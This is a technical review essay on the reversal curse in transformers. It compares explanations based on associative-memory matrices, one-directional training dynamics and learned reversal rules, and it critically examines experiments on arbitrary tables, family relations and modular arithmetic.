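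A comparison with arbitrary tables is missing. One could give random permutations of the numbers from −99 to 98 the same kind of six-letter names, train the same model on them with the same prompts, and ask the same reversed questions. If the model failed on these tables but succeeded on x + 14, the rule would explain the difference. Even then, an experiment on a pretrained model couldn't show whether having a rule is enough, or whether the model must also have learned that rule's inverse in pretraining.

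## The view that forward training stores only one direction

A rival explanation is based on the direction of training instead of the structure of the mapping. When a network learns to answer b after a, training changes the weights that lead from a to b. Different weights would lead from b back to a, and on this view training on forward questions doesn't change them. A structured family might offer a way around this, but an arbitrary table doesn't, so the network should be unable to answer reverse questions about the table however well it has learned the forward ones.

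### A memory made of one matrix

A single matrix can store a table. Teuvo Kohonen described such a memory in 1972, and Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, still use it as a benchmark. For three pairs, the matrix is

W = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + b₃a₃ᵀ,

where each aᵢ and bᵢ is a column vector and bᵢaᵢᵀ is the grid of all products of an entry of bᵢ with an entry of aᵢ. The simplest choice gives each of the six tokens its own coordinate, so that its vector contains a single 1 and all the vectors are orthogonal. With inputs along the top and answers down the side, W looks like this:

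| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a₃** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b₁** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b₂** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b₃** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying W by a₁ gives b₁(a₁ᵀa₁) + b₂(a₂ᵀa₁) + b₃(a₃ᵀa₁). The first bracket is 1 and the other two are 0, so the result is b₁. The transpose, Wᵀ = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + a₃b₃ᵀ, maps b₁ back to a₁, so the matrix contains the whole inverse. But the forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into an answer, multiplies only by W. When the prompt is b₁, the result Wb₁ is zero because b₁ is orthogonal to every a. All six tokens then get a logit of 0 and a probability of 1/6.

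Bart Kosko's 1988 bidirectional associative memory recalls in both directions, multiplying by W in one and by Wᵀ in the other. A transformer has no second mode that multiplies by the transposed weights.

If inputs and outputs share tokens, the memory fails differently, by returning the forward answer instead of the inverse. For the shift by 2 modulo 5, W is a 5 × 5 permutation matrix that maps the vector for 4 to the vector for 1, but the inverse answer is 2. This memory therefore gives a wrong answer with high confidence, whereas the output of the one above was no better than a guess.

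Real embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so their vectors overlap a little. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) models fact storage with a random embedding for each input and a random unembedding for each answer, and shows that the number of pairs such a memory can hold grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Barnfield and colleagues found the exact limit for a d × d matrix and n pairs of random vectors. When n is large, some matrix ranks every right answer first if d² is above 2n ln n, and no matrix does if d² is below that. As a rough guide, 97 pairs need about 30 dimensions.

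Once the vectors overlap, even the transpose may not give the inverse. Suppose that W gives these scores for two pairs:

| | Input a₁ | Input a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer b₁** | 1 | 2 |
| **Answer b₂** | 0 | 3 |

Each right answer has the largest number in its column, so both forward answers are correct. Using Wᵀ means comparing numbers within a row instead, and in the first row a₂ has a larger number than a₁. Forward training doesn't guarantee that the right answer has the largest number in its row, because it only compares numbers within columns.

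### Why one weight grows and its mirror image doesn't

Kohonen's matrix is written down by hand, so it leaves open what gradient descent would do. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, studied this in a bilinear model, which is roughly a one-layer transformer whose prompt is a single token. The token vectors are fixed, and the logit of answer y after input x is yᵀWx (they write the same matrix the other way round). A training step on the pair (x, y) changes W by

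η(y − ȳ)xᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and ȳ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The step moves the output for x towards y and away from whatever the model would have said.

If each token has its own coordinate, this changes only the column for x. With the six tokens above, W starting at zero and η set to 1, one step on (a₁, b₁) raises the weight from a₁ to b₁ from 0 to 5/6 and lowers the other five weights in that column to −1/6. The probability of b₁ after a₁ rises from 17% to 35%. The reverse weight, from b₁ to a₁, is in the column for b₁, which is still all zeros. Further steps on the same pair don't change that column, because b₁ is never the input. Jeon and colleagues prove that, for two-token sequences, the forward probability approaches 1 as training continues, while the reverse probability stays at exactly one divided by the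 size of the vocabulary.

With random vectors, the separation is only approximate. The step changes the reversed score, xᵀWy, by η · xᵀ(y − ȳ) · xᵀy. The last factor is the overlap between two unrelated tokens, typically about 1/√d, or 0.04 in 768 dimensions, so the reversed score changes very little.

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a bound. Their training set contains n − 1 pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order, and the test asks for that last pair in reverse. For any small ε they choose, and with enough dimensions, it holds with high probability throughout training that

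(reversal loss now ÷ reversal loss at the start) ≥ (training loss now ÷ training loss at the start)^ε.

With ε = 0.01, the training loss can fall to a millionth of its initial value while the reversal loss stays at or above 87% of its initial value. A second theorem bounds the reversal loss when the training loss first drops below any chosen target. With 800 tokens, the correct reversed answer can still have a probability below 1/400, compared with 1/800 for pure guessing. Both results also apply to a pretrained model whose initial probabilities for the new pairs are close to uniform, so having already learned reversal on other material does not help such a model here.

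They prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer with three-token sequences, "A → B" and "B ← A", in which the arrows are tokens. The forward probability approaches 1, and the probability of the held-out reverse never exceeds chance. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last token of a prompt, the arrow, cannot attend to itself in their model. The prediction after "B ←" therefore depends on B alone and would be the same after "B →", so the model cannot learn what "←" means from any training data. The theorem shows that the stored pair doesn't reverse by itself, but it doesn't show that a network with access to the arrow would fail to learn reversal.

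The proofs also depend on the tokens being unrelated. The same paper tests a related problem, where a network learns A → B and B → C and then has to go straight from A to C. With unrelated tokens, it fails for much the same reason as in reversal, since no training step raises the weight from A to C. But when the three members of each chain shared a token, as in "A 17", "B 17" and "C 17", the network got unseen chains right. Orthogonal embeddings are therefore a fair model of an arbitrary table but a poor one of a structured family. In addition on a circle, for example, the embeddings overlap systematically, so training on one pair affects many others.

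### A random bijection in 24 layers

To test the prediction in deeper networks, Zhu and colleagues trained 24-layer transformers with the GPT-2 design and 12 attention heads per layer on a vocabulary of about 800 tokens. They drew two disjoint sets of 200 tokens and paired them by a random bijection, so the mapping was arbitrary. For 140 pairs, they trained the networks on both "A → B" and "B ← A". For the other 60, they trained on one of the two, picked at random, and tested on the other. After 3,000 passes through the data, the networks predicted the training sentences almost perfectly. On the 60 held-out sentences, they did no better than a uniform guess, averaged over ten random seeds.

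The logits showed the asymmetry too. Prompted with a single entity token, the networks produced a high logit for its partner whenever training had included that order. For orders left out of training, the logits were close to zero, as in the bilinear model. The failure persisted with 12 or 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, with entities of two or three tokens, and with frozen embeddings.

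Two features of the experiment limit what it proves. It used a single learning rate and a single, very strong weight decay setting, and weight decay matters in later work on reversal. Also, 140 two-way pairs may be too few to learn a general rule from, a possibility that researchers have studied separately.

The networks had no such trouble when the fact was in the prompt. In another experiment, every sentence had the form "A R B ⇔ B R⁻¹ A", with R and R⁻¹ as markers for a relation and its inverse, and the network had to supply the final A. It succeeded on combinations of A and B that it hadn't seen in training. This is a very easy version of reversal, since the network only needs to copy the first token of the sentence. Still, the result fits the view that the difficulty is in reversing facts stored in the weights. *Latent learning* (2025) proposes retrieving old training examples into the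 prompt, where the network can reverse them more easily.

### Filling the empty block

Ma and colleagues reach the same diagnosis by a different route and also show how fragile the one-way memory is. In their one-layer transformer, a question consists of an entity and a relation, with embeddings z_s and z_r. Attention gives each a weight of one half, so the scores are ½Wz_s + ½Wz_r. Unlike in the earlier proofs, W is the product of two matrices that train separately. As a result, gradient descent tends towards a different solution. Among the matrices that answer every training question by a margin of at least 1, it tends towards one with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. Keeping it small favors matrices that use few directions.

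In the six-by-six table above, the lower left block maps a's to b's and holds the forward facts. The upper right block maps b's to a's, which is necessary for answering reversed questions. According to Theorem 3.3 of the paper, after forward-only training, if the optimal matrix is unique, a reversed question gives all the a's the same score. The upper right block is zero in the solution because nothing in the training data requires entries there, and any nonzero entry would increase the norm.

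Their remedy, adding identity examples such as "The name of Alice is Alice", forces positive entries into the upper left block, which leads from a's to a's, and the lower right block, from b's to b's. The effect is easiest to see for a single pair, where each block shrinks to one number and W becomes

| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer a** | 1 | g |
| **Answer b** | 1 | 1 |

The training data fix the three 1s, at least as minimum values, and leave g free. If g is 0, the singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62, and the nuclear norm is 2.24. If g is 1, the two columns are identical, the singular values are 2 and 0, and the norm is 2. The lowest-norm fit therefore includes the reverse link, although no training example required it. The full problem has many pairs and some further terms, and Ma and colleagues prove that g is positive there too (Theorem 3.4).

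In this small grid, however, a reversed question about b now gives a and b the same score, so the relation has to break the tie. In the training data, the answer for a is b under the forward relation and a under the identity relation. The forward relation must therefore push the scores towards the b's in general. Since the reverse relation is assumed to have the opposite embedding, z_r₋ = −z_r₊, it pushes the scores towards the a's and breaks the tie in favour of a, the correct answer.

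Without that assumption, the remedy fails in this model. If the inverse marker had its own coordinate that never occurred in training, W would map it to zero. The identity relation also contributes zero because its embedding is the zero vector, so "the inverse partner of b" would get the same scores as "the name of b", and the model would answer b. The identity examples link each b to the right a, but the experimenters put in by hand the knowledge that the marker means "go back to the other set". The assumption is not enough by itself either, because Theorem 3.3 includes it and the model still fails.

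As predicted, a one-layer model trained on ten pairs with these embeddings answered every reversed question correctly when its training included the identity examples. Without them, its performance on the reversed questions stayed at its starting level.

The headline result of 50% for a pretrained language model needs qualification. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 100 randomly matched couples. With the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversed facts. It repeated the name in the question about 60% of the time, for example answering "Bob" to "The wife of Bob is?". The one-layer model would give the same answer if the inverse marker contributed nothing.

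The version that reached nearly 50% used three kinds of statement: "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model learns to answer "Bob" when asked for the name of either "Alice's husband" or "Bob", and it often then gives "Alice" as the wife of Bob, as it does for "Alice's husband". No training sentence leads from Bob to Alice. But training does include the word "wife", with every woman's name as an answer to it, so this isn't forward-only training in the strict sense. Accuracy also depended on name length and weight decay. It was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long. It was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45. Weight decay has a role in the paper's theory because it also favors a small nuclear norm.

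The remedy confirms the one-way view's claim that forward facts alone leave the reverse block empty. But it also shows that a single layer can hold the inverse and that training can fill it in without reversed examples, so the block is empty because of the data, not a limit of the architecture.

### When both directions get training

The one-way view would need revising if inverses were harder for a transformer to learn, because failure in reverse might then reflect difficulty instead of missing training. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, measured this difficulty using random strings of eight letters and digits. A randomly initialized GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, trained on 40,000 pairs, either from A to B or from B to A. The study doesn't test the reversal curse, because the inverse direction gets its own training. It has no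 held-out pairs and reports only how well the network fitted the training data.

The key setting is K, the number of inputs that share an output. When K = 1, the mapping is a bijection. When K = 5, each B belongs to five A's, so the best possible network can only spread its probability evenly over five strings when predicting A from B, which gives a loss of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Sahasrabudhe subtracts this unavoidable loss and reports the excess. For comparison, Sahasrabudhe also trained a multilayer perceptron, without a causal mask, on the same pairs.

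| Inputs per output | GPT-2, A to B | GPT-2, B to A | Perceptron, A to B | Perceptron, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

For the bijection, the two directions were equally hard, as expected, because swapping the two columns of a random table gives another random table. The 1.16-nat gap appears only with five inputs per output, where the mapping is no longer a bijection and so has no strict inverse.

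Sahasrabudhe attributes that gap to the causal transformer or the way it trains, since the perceptron's gap was only 0.22. A simpler explanation may be that the inverse task requires more memorization. With the unavoidable part added back, the B-to-A loss is almost constant, at 3.60, 3.68 and 3.65 for K = 1, 5 and 8, while the forward task became much easier. With K = 5 there are only 8,000 different B's to learn instead of 40,000, but the inverse task still has 40,000 different A's. Counted roughly, the inverse answers contain more than twice as much information as the forward ones. A network that is still memorizing will be further behind on the larger task.

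GPT-2 had not finished memorizing when training stopped after 20 passes through the data. Its loss of 3.60 nats means a probability of about 2.7% for the right answer, whether one counts per token or per string, while a memorized table would have a loss near zero. The perceptron had 50 passes and a learning rate ten times as high, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The tie at K = 1 shows that the directions were equally hard early in learning. A transformer would probably also finish memorizing both equally fast, because random tables are symmetric, but the tie doesn't show this.

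### Which claims are theorems

The theorems all cover models with at most one layer, and each simplifies something that real training changes. Zhu and colleagues fix the token vectors in the bilinear model, and in the transformer they start the combined weights at zero and treat them as directly trainable. Ma and colleagues fix the attention and choose the relation embeddings. Within these limits, the theorems show that forward training on unrelated tokens leaves the reversed answer at or near chance, and that identity examples can repair this if the inverse marker already has the right embedding. Neither proof extends to a deep network, where facts about different tokens pass through the same hidden layers and there is no single weight from b to a that training could leave unchanged.

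The evidence for deeper networks is experimental, and it also supports this view. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on facts in one order. The most recent model, Qwen 3.5 4B, scored between 81% and 100% in the trained order on five sets of facts and at most 3% in reverse. The best reverse score across the three models was 15.9%. Models trained to fill in masked words did far better in reverse, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* attributes their success to the reversed answer having been a training target. When the training never masked the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where this comparison was possible. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy stayed near 0% even on a set of 39,800 sequences that left out only 200 reversed facts.

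## The view that a reversal rule learned elsewhere can invert arbitrary tables

A network trained only on "A → B" may not learn the reverse of that pair, but it could learn how to reverse it from other pairs. Suppose a network trains on both "A → B" and "B ← A" for thousands of pairs, and only on "A → B" for a few hundred more. It might learn from the thousands that "←" undoes "→", and then apply this rule to the few hundred. The rule doesn't depend on which A belongs to which B, so it fits a random table as well as a shift. If this view is right, a table's randomness doesn't prevent a network from inverting it. Success depends on which other pairs the network has seen in both directions, and whether it stores pairs in a form that the rule can use.

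### How one rule can cover a random table

A bilinear relation matrix shows how this could work. Give each entity a single vector, which serves both in questions and as an answer, and give each relation a matrix M. The score for the claim that the relation takes subject s to object o is sᵀMo. This is a single number, and a number equals its own transpose, so

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs.

If the inverse relation has the matrix Mᵀ, a reversed fact always gets the same score as the forward fact, so training that raises one score raises the other.

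The token vectors are fixed in the bilinear model that Zhu and colleagues analyzed, so the matrix has to store every pair. In the scheme above, the entity vectors store the pairs and the matrix stores only the rule.

For example, take any random table and give each pair a random unit vector uᵢ as its code. Let the vector for aᵢ be (uᵢ, 0) and the vector for bᵢ be (0, uᵢ), and let M compare the first half of the subject with the second half of the object. The score of aᵢ with bⱼ is then uᵢ · uⱼ, which is 1 for the right partner and close to 0 for the others if the codes are high-dimensional. The transpose compares the second half of the subject with the first half of the object, so it leads from each b back to its a. Neither matrix contains any information about the table. The transpose inverts the relation even though M, unlike the orthogonal matrices of a group, has no matrix inverse.

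Forward training can produce such codes. To raise aᵀMb, training moves a in the direction Mb and b in the direction Mᵀa, so a forward question changes both of the pair's vectors. The network must still learn that the inverse marker stands for Mᵀ, but examples from other pairs can teach it this because Mᵀ is the same for all pairs.

A transformer can represent such a scheme, but it also has many ways to answer forward questions without one.

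### Many two-way examples, no reversal

In their original work on the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues included some facts in both orders to see whether these would teach the model to reverse others. Another of their experiments tested this on a larger scale. They trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering 1,100 questions. One version of the instructions put the question before the answer, and the other put the answer first ("Answer with … when you see …"). For 1,000 of the questions, training also included the question followed by its answer, so the models had 1,000 demonstrations of how to turn an instruction into a response. On the other 100 questions, the models scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first and below 7% when they had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the scores below 7% to chance.

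*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a purely symbolic version with far more pairs. The experiment randomly matched 10,000 entities one-to-one with 10,000 others. An eight-layer transformer trained on all 10,000 forward statements, such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42", and on half of the backward ones, such as "b54 b42 is a feature of a12 a64". After 500 passes through the data, it got 0.0% of the other 5,000 backward statements right, whether the names were two, three or five words long.

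### A random table that a transformer did invert

Wang and Sun got a very different result. Their data had six relations, each with an inverse. For every relation, they paired the entities one-to-one at random, so an entity's partner under one relation can't be used to predict its partner under another. For every five entities whose facts appeared in both directions, three had facts in only one direction, and the test covered the missing direction. Each entity had a single embedding.

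Wang and Sun measured success by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, the model ranks the candidate answers by their scores. The question counts 1 if the right answer comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, and the measure is the average over all questions. With 2,500 candidates, a random ranking would give about 0.003. Their models scored between 0.81 and 0.975 on the missing direction, across data sets with different numbers of entities and transformers of different depths.

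These numbers also bound ordinary accuracy, the share of cases in which the right answer is ranked first. A case scores at most ½ when the right answer is not ranked first, so a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 implies an accuracy between 62% and 81%. For 0.975, the range is 95% to 97.5%.

This is strong evidence that a transformer can invert pairs from an arbitrary table. There was no formula from which the model could have calculated the answers, and it could not have learned them from the two-way facts, which concerned other entities. It must have used what it learned from the one-way facts to answer in the opposite direction.

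However, the result does not show that the network can invert a whole table from forward training alone. Training included thousands of correct answers for each of the six inverse relations, so the network had seen a large part of every inverse table. It never had to invert a relation whose inverse was entirely new, so it may have learned six separate rules instead of one general notion of "inverse".

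Their design also trained the network on the withheld entities more than a single forward table would. If each entity belongs to one pair per relation and a coin toss decides which direction to train, then on average 31 out of 32 entities appear as both a subject and an answer across the six relations. The network has therefore usually learned to read the token that begins the reversed question. In the 24-layer experiment by Zhu and colleagues, each withheld pair occurred in only one training sentence, so the token that began the reversed question had never begun a training sentence.

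### Why two-token names break it

Accuracy on the missing direction fell to 0.0% when entity names had two tokens instead of one. The facts, the rule and the arbitrary pairing are the same in both cases, which suggests that the obstacle is how the network encodes an entity.

Wang and Sun connect this to the binding problem, the question in cognitive science and neuroscience of how a system combines separate features into one concept. They propose two causes, one of which is inconsistency, meaning that the network encodes an entity differently as a subject and as an object. If a name is one token with one embedding, both roles use the same vector. If a name is two tokens, the network reads both before it has a vector for the whole name, but when the name is the answer, it only has to predict the first token and then the second. Ordinary training never requires the vector from which it predicts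 "b54" to resemble the vector it builds after reading "b54 b42". A rule that exchanges subject and object cannot work if the entity has no common vector in the two roles.

The other cause is entanglement, where learning about one entity disturbs others with similar names. Consider a layer with weight matrix W. If the activations entering it are α for one name and β for another, the layer gives the two entities the vectors Wα and Wβ. Suppose a training example about the first entity calls for moving its vector in the direction −g. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

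ΔW = −η g αᵀ.

The two vectors then change by

ΔWα = −η (αᵀα) g and ΔWβ = −η (αᵀβ) g.

The other entity also moves in the same direction, by an amount proportional to αᵀβ, even though the example did not involve it. If each entity has its own embedding, α and β are one-hot vectors with their 1s in different positions, so αᵀβ = 0 and there is no interference.

Suppose the activations for two-word names mark only which words are present. Then αᵀα = 2, and αᵀβ = 1 for two names that share a word, so an update for one name has half as much effect on the other. Golovneva and colleagues built their names from 100 words per position, so each two-word name shares a word with about 198 others. If the updates for those names point in unrelated directions, their combined effect on the name is about seven times that of its own update. Hidden layers can make the activations for similar names more distinct,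 but only through training.

To deal with inconsistency, Wang and Sun built a model on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the answer's vector instead of its tokens. An entity then has the same kind of vector whether it is the subject or the object. They describe it as the first design to break the reversal curse without specialized data augmentation or non-causal masking. It worked on names that span several tokens, which supports their diagnosis of inconsistency.

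Adding memory layers improved generalization further. A memory layer has many slots but uses only a few for each input, so α and β are mostly zeros. If each name used 32 of 10,000 slots at random, two names would share only about 0.1 slots on average, and αᵀβ would usually be zero. The improvement therefore fits with interference being part of the problem. But it is weaker evidence than measuring αᵀβ directly, because memory layers also change how much a network can store.

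Results from other groups point the same way. Golovneva and colleagues found a remedy for their symbolic task in training on every statement twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order. This puts b before a for every pair, so it is no longer a test of a rule learned elsewhere, but it shows what names can do. Reversing every word also turns "b54 b42" into "b42 b54", and a model has to recognize the two as the same entity:

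| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Also with all words reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Also reversed, but with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to convert between the two forms of a name. Ma and colleagues' remedy, the Identity Bridge, also worked far better on one-token names than on three-token names.

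### One-token names are not enough

Zhu and colleagues used one token per entity and still saw no reversal, so multi-token names can't explain all the failures. Giving a token the same vector in questions and answers isn't enough either, since they based their networks on the standard GPT-2 design, which already does this.

A larger set of two-way facts doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Next-token training failed on the set of 39,800 sequences, which comes from *Latent learning*, where a 12-layer transformer failed in the same way. The set covers 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. Every entity was the subject of 20 forward facts, so lack of practice with the tokens is unlikely to explain the failure.

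| Experiment | Facts trained in both orders | Relations | Result on withheld facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 140 | 1 | Chance |
| Golovneva and colleagues | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0% |
| *Latent learning* | 19,800 | 20 | Close to 0% |
| Wang and Sun, one-token names | Thousands | 6 | Mean reciprocal rank 0.81 to 0.975 |

In *Latent learning*, an eighth of the transformer's training sequences stated a fact and its reverse together. From these paired sequences, the model learned a reversal rule that it could apply to other facts in the prompt, but not to facts stored only in its weights. When the researchers put the relevant training example back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, the model did very well on the 200 withheld reversals. For a model trained without the paired sequences, the same help raised accuracy to only about 12%.

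The training objective also matters. On the same benchmark, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports 100% accuracy for a model trained to fill in masked words and 99.5% for a decoder-only model whose training included masked copies of the facts. Both were trained to predict A from the incomplete statement "… > B", but neither had seen the withheld statement "B < A". Getting from one to the other required matching each inverse relation to its forward relation, which the models could have learned only from the other facts. A learned rule can therefore carry over to new pairs in an arbitrary table, at least once the network has been trained to recall A from B in some form.

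Wang and Sun's one-token models had no such practice, so their success remains the exception. Their experiment differs from *Latent learning* in several ways, so comparing the two isn't enough to show which difference matters. For instance, *Latent learning* added up to five random tokens before and after each fact, so the entities kept changing position.

### Families and weight decay

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, found that networks can differ just as sharply when they all train on the same data. They generated 1,000 families of ten people with eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For 500 families, the training data contained all 36 facts. For the other 500, they left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers but kept the other 24, including those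 about sons and daughters. They then tested the networks on the missing facts.

Kim and colleagues trained 27 transformers with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters, using nine weight decay settings from 0 to 6 and three random starting points for each. All 27 got every training fact right. With weight decay below 1, they all did poorly on the withheld facts. At higher settings, some models exceeded 98% on those facts, while others stayed below 40%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse depends on how a model encodes its knowledge and is not an inherent limitation of transformers.

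A score below 40% is close to guessing here. The prompt contains the family name, and each family has only three fathers and three mothers, so a model that could identify them but didn't know which children were theirs would score 33%. To get from there to 98%, a model only has to choose correctly among three people, which is much easier than picking one entity out of thousands, as Wang and Sun's models did.

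Weight decay probably helps for the same reason as in grokking, since storing one shared structure can take smaller weights than storing each direction separately. But increasing it does not always help. Kim and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights at each training step by the learning rate times the weight decay. At the peak learning rate, their weight decay settings of 1 to 6 shrank the weights by between 0.03% and 0.18% per step. Zhu and colleagues also used AdamW, but their settings come to 0.9%, at least five times as much, and their networks failed. A middle setting also did best in Ma and colleagues' language-model experiments. Weight decay makes reversal possible but does not guarantee it, since models with the same setting but different starting points could either succeed or fail.

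### The bilinear probe and the transpose test

To find out how the successful models encode families, Kim and colleagues trained probes, small models that read information from a network's activations. They took the vector at the last token of each person's name and looked for a matrix M for each relation so that sᵀMo is 1 for true facts and 0 for false ones. If the rows of A are the vectors for all the people and X is a grid with a 1 for each true fact, the probe minimizes

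½‖X − AMAᵀ‖² + ½λ‖M‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the penalty on large entries in M.

Each M has more than 800,000 entries (896 × 896), but the 125 families used to fit it contain only 375 husband facts, so fitting those facts would prove little. The informative test is on 125 other families, where the probe reached over 95% accuracy in layers 6 to 9 of the successful models. In the failing models, accuracy stayed low in every layer, often near the 33% that a probe would get by using the family but not the subject. Two simpler probes, which modeled a relation as a linear map or as a fixed shift between vectors, did poorly even on the successful models. The fixed shift worked only for husband and wife.

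Kim and colleagues then tested whether the transpose of one relation's matrix predicts the inverse relation. They used the husband matrix to find wives and the brother matrix to find sisters, and vice versa. Accuracy was high in the same middle layers of the successful models and low in the models that failed.

This sounds like direct evidence that the network inverts relations by transposing, but the result follows almost automatically from the probe. In these families, A is B's husband exactly when B is A's wife, so the grid for "wife" is the transpose of the grid for "husband". Swapping rows and columns doesn't change the sum of squared entries:

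‖Xᵀ − AMᵀAᵀ‖² = ‖X − AMAᵀ‖².

If M is the best matrix for "husband", Mᵀ is the best matrix for "wife". Mᵀ can differ from the matrix fitted for "wife" only because Kim and colleagues chose λ separately for each relation. The same holds for "brother" and "sister", because every pair of siblings in the data is one boy and one girl. So the transpose test largely repeats the ordinary probe for "wife" and "sister", and would have given the same result even if the network treated the relations in each pair as unrelated.

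It also covers only relations that the models learned in both directions. The withheld relations have no simple inverse. A father has both a son and a daughter, and a son has two parents, so neither "father" nor "son" is a bijection.

The composition tests are more informative, because the way the probe is fitted doesn't guarantee success on them. Multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gave a matrix that identified fathers, as it should, since a child's father is the mother's husband. Three similar products also worked in the successful models. This suggests that these models' vectors describe people in coordinates shared across several relations.

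### Why the families are not an arbitrary table

The names in these families are random, but every family has the same structure. It has three couples, each with a son and a daughter, and the third couple is the son of one of the other couples and the daughter of the other. A network that has identified which of the ten positions a person holds can find all of that person's relatives with rules that hold for every family. A random table on thousands of entities has no such positions.

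The same information also appears several times. In one of the sample families, Cody's son is Julian, his wife Ebony's son is Julian, and his daughter Jamie's brother is Julian. A model could combine these facts to infer that Cody is Julian's father. It would still have to use at least one fact in reverse, because none of the remaining facts lead from a child to a parent. But it has several chances to do so, whereas an arbitrary table gives it only one for each pair.

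The format of the training text makes the test easier still. Kim and colleagues put all the facts about a family into one document and trained on 1,000 versions of it, each with the sentences in a different order. A sentence that ends in "Julian" therefore often comes before one that begins with "Ebony", so the model repeatedly has to predict the mother's name after seeing the child's, even though the withheld sentences never occur. This couldn't happen in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where each fact was a separate sequence.

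An editing experiment in the same paper avoids that problem. Kim and colleagues changed one fact in a trained model, replacing A's husband B with another family member, B′. They trained only the output weights of one layer's multilayer perceptron on that fact, then asked for B′'s wife, who should now be A, and for the parent and child relations that follow from the change. They made 50 such edits per model. Successful and failing models both learned the edited fact almost perfectly, but only the successful ones generally updated the facts that followed from it. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy correlated strongly with this ability (R² = 0.94), although a gap between a successful and a failing group can produce a high correlation on its own.

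Here a model learns a new pairing from a single forward statement and can then answer in reverse, as the rule-learning view predicts. Its training data included "husband" and "wife" in both directions for all 1,000 families, and the new partner came from a family already in that data. The closest equivalent test for an arbitrary table would be to change one random pair in a model like Wang and Sun's by training only on the forward direction, and then ask for the inverse.

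## Do networks trained from scratch on group operations also learn the inverse?

GPT-3.5 could undo functions such as x + 883, but its pretraining had included subtraction. A small transformer trained from random weights on an operation table is a cleaner test of the structural view. If it learns addition by rotating points around circles, it lacks only a reflection to compute the inverse. Forward training doesn't require that reflection because the target is always the sum.

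No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a network from scratch only on addition and then tests whether it can recover an operand. Researchers have studied the question indirectly, by moving parts of an addition network into a subtraction network and by searching trained networks for other algebraic concepts.

### Moving parts from addition to subtraction

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested how much of what a network learns from one operation carries over to another. They trained one-layer transformers on operations modulo 97, using 30% of the 9,409 pairs. Each prompt has three tokens (a, the operation and b), and the network gives its answer at b's position. Once a network had grokked one operation, they froze either the embedding alone or both the attention layer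 and the perceptron, then trained the rest, including the unembedding, from scratch on another operation.

| First operation → second | Frozen embedding | Frozen layers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition → subtraction | Speeds up learning | Fails |
| Subtraction → addition | Speeds up learning | Fails |
| Addition → multiplication | Hinders learning | Speeds up learning |
| Multiplication → addition | Hinders learning | Speeds up learning |

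The embedding results are what we would expect from the structural view, since addition and subtraction can use the same circles. But a good embedding only speeds up training. The networks also learned all three operations with a fixed random embedding.

The results for frozen layers look worse for the structural view. If subtraction is addition with one rotation reversed, layers that add should be most of the way to subtracting. Part of the trouble may lie in the design, which uses the same embedding for a and b. Suppose the frozen layers simply add. A new embedding can rename every number n as σ(n), and a new unembedding can rename the results by a map γ, so the network can compute any operation of the form

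γ(σ(a) + σ(b)).

Swapping a and b never changes this result. Multiplication of nonzero numbers has this form, because it is addition with the tokens renamed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) trained a network like that of Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113. The network grokked after 9,000 to 14,000 passes through the data, about as long as addition took. Subtraction doesn't have this form, because 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 differ. The embedding would have to turn b into −b and leave a unchanged, which it can't do with one vector per number.

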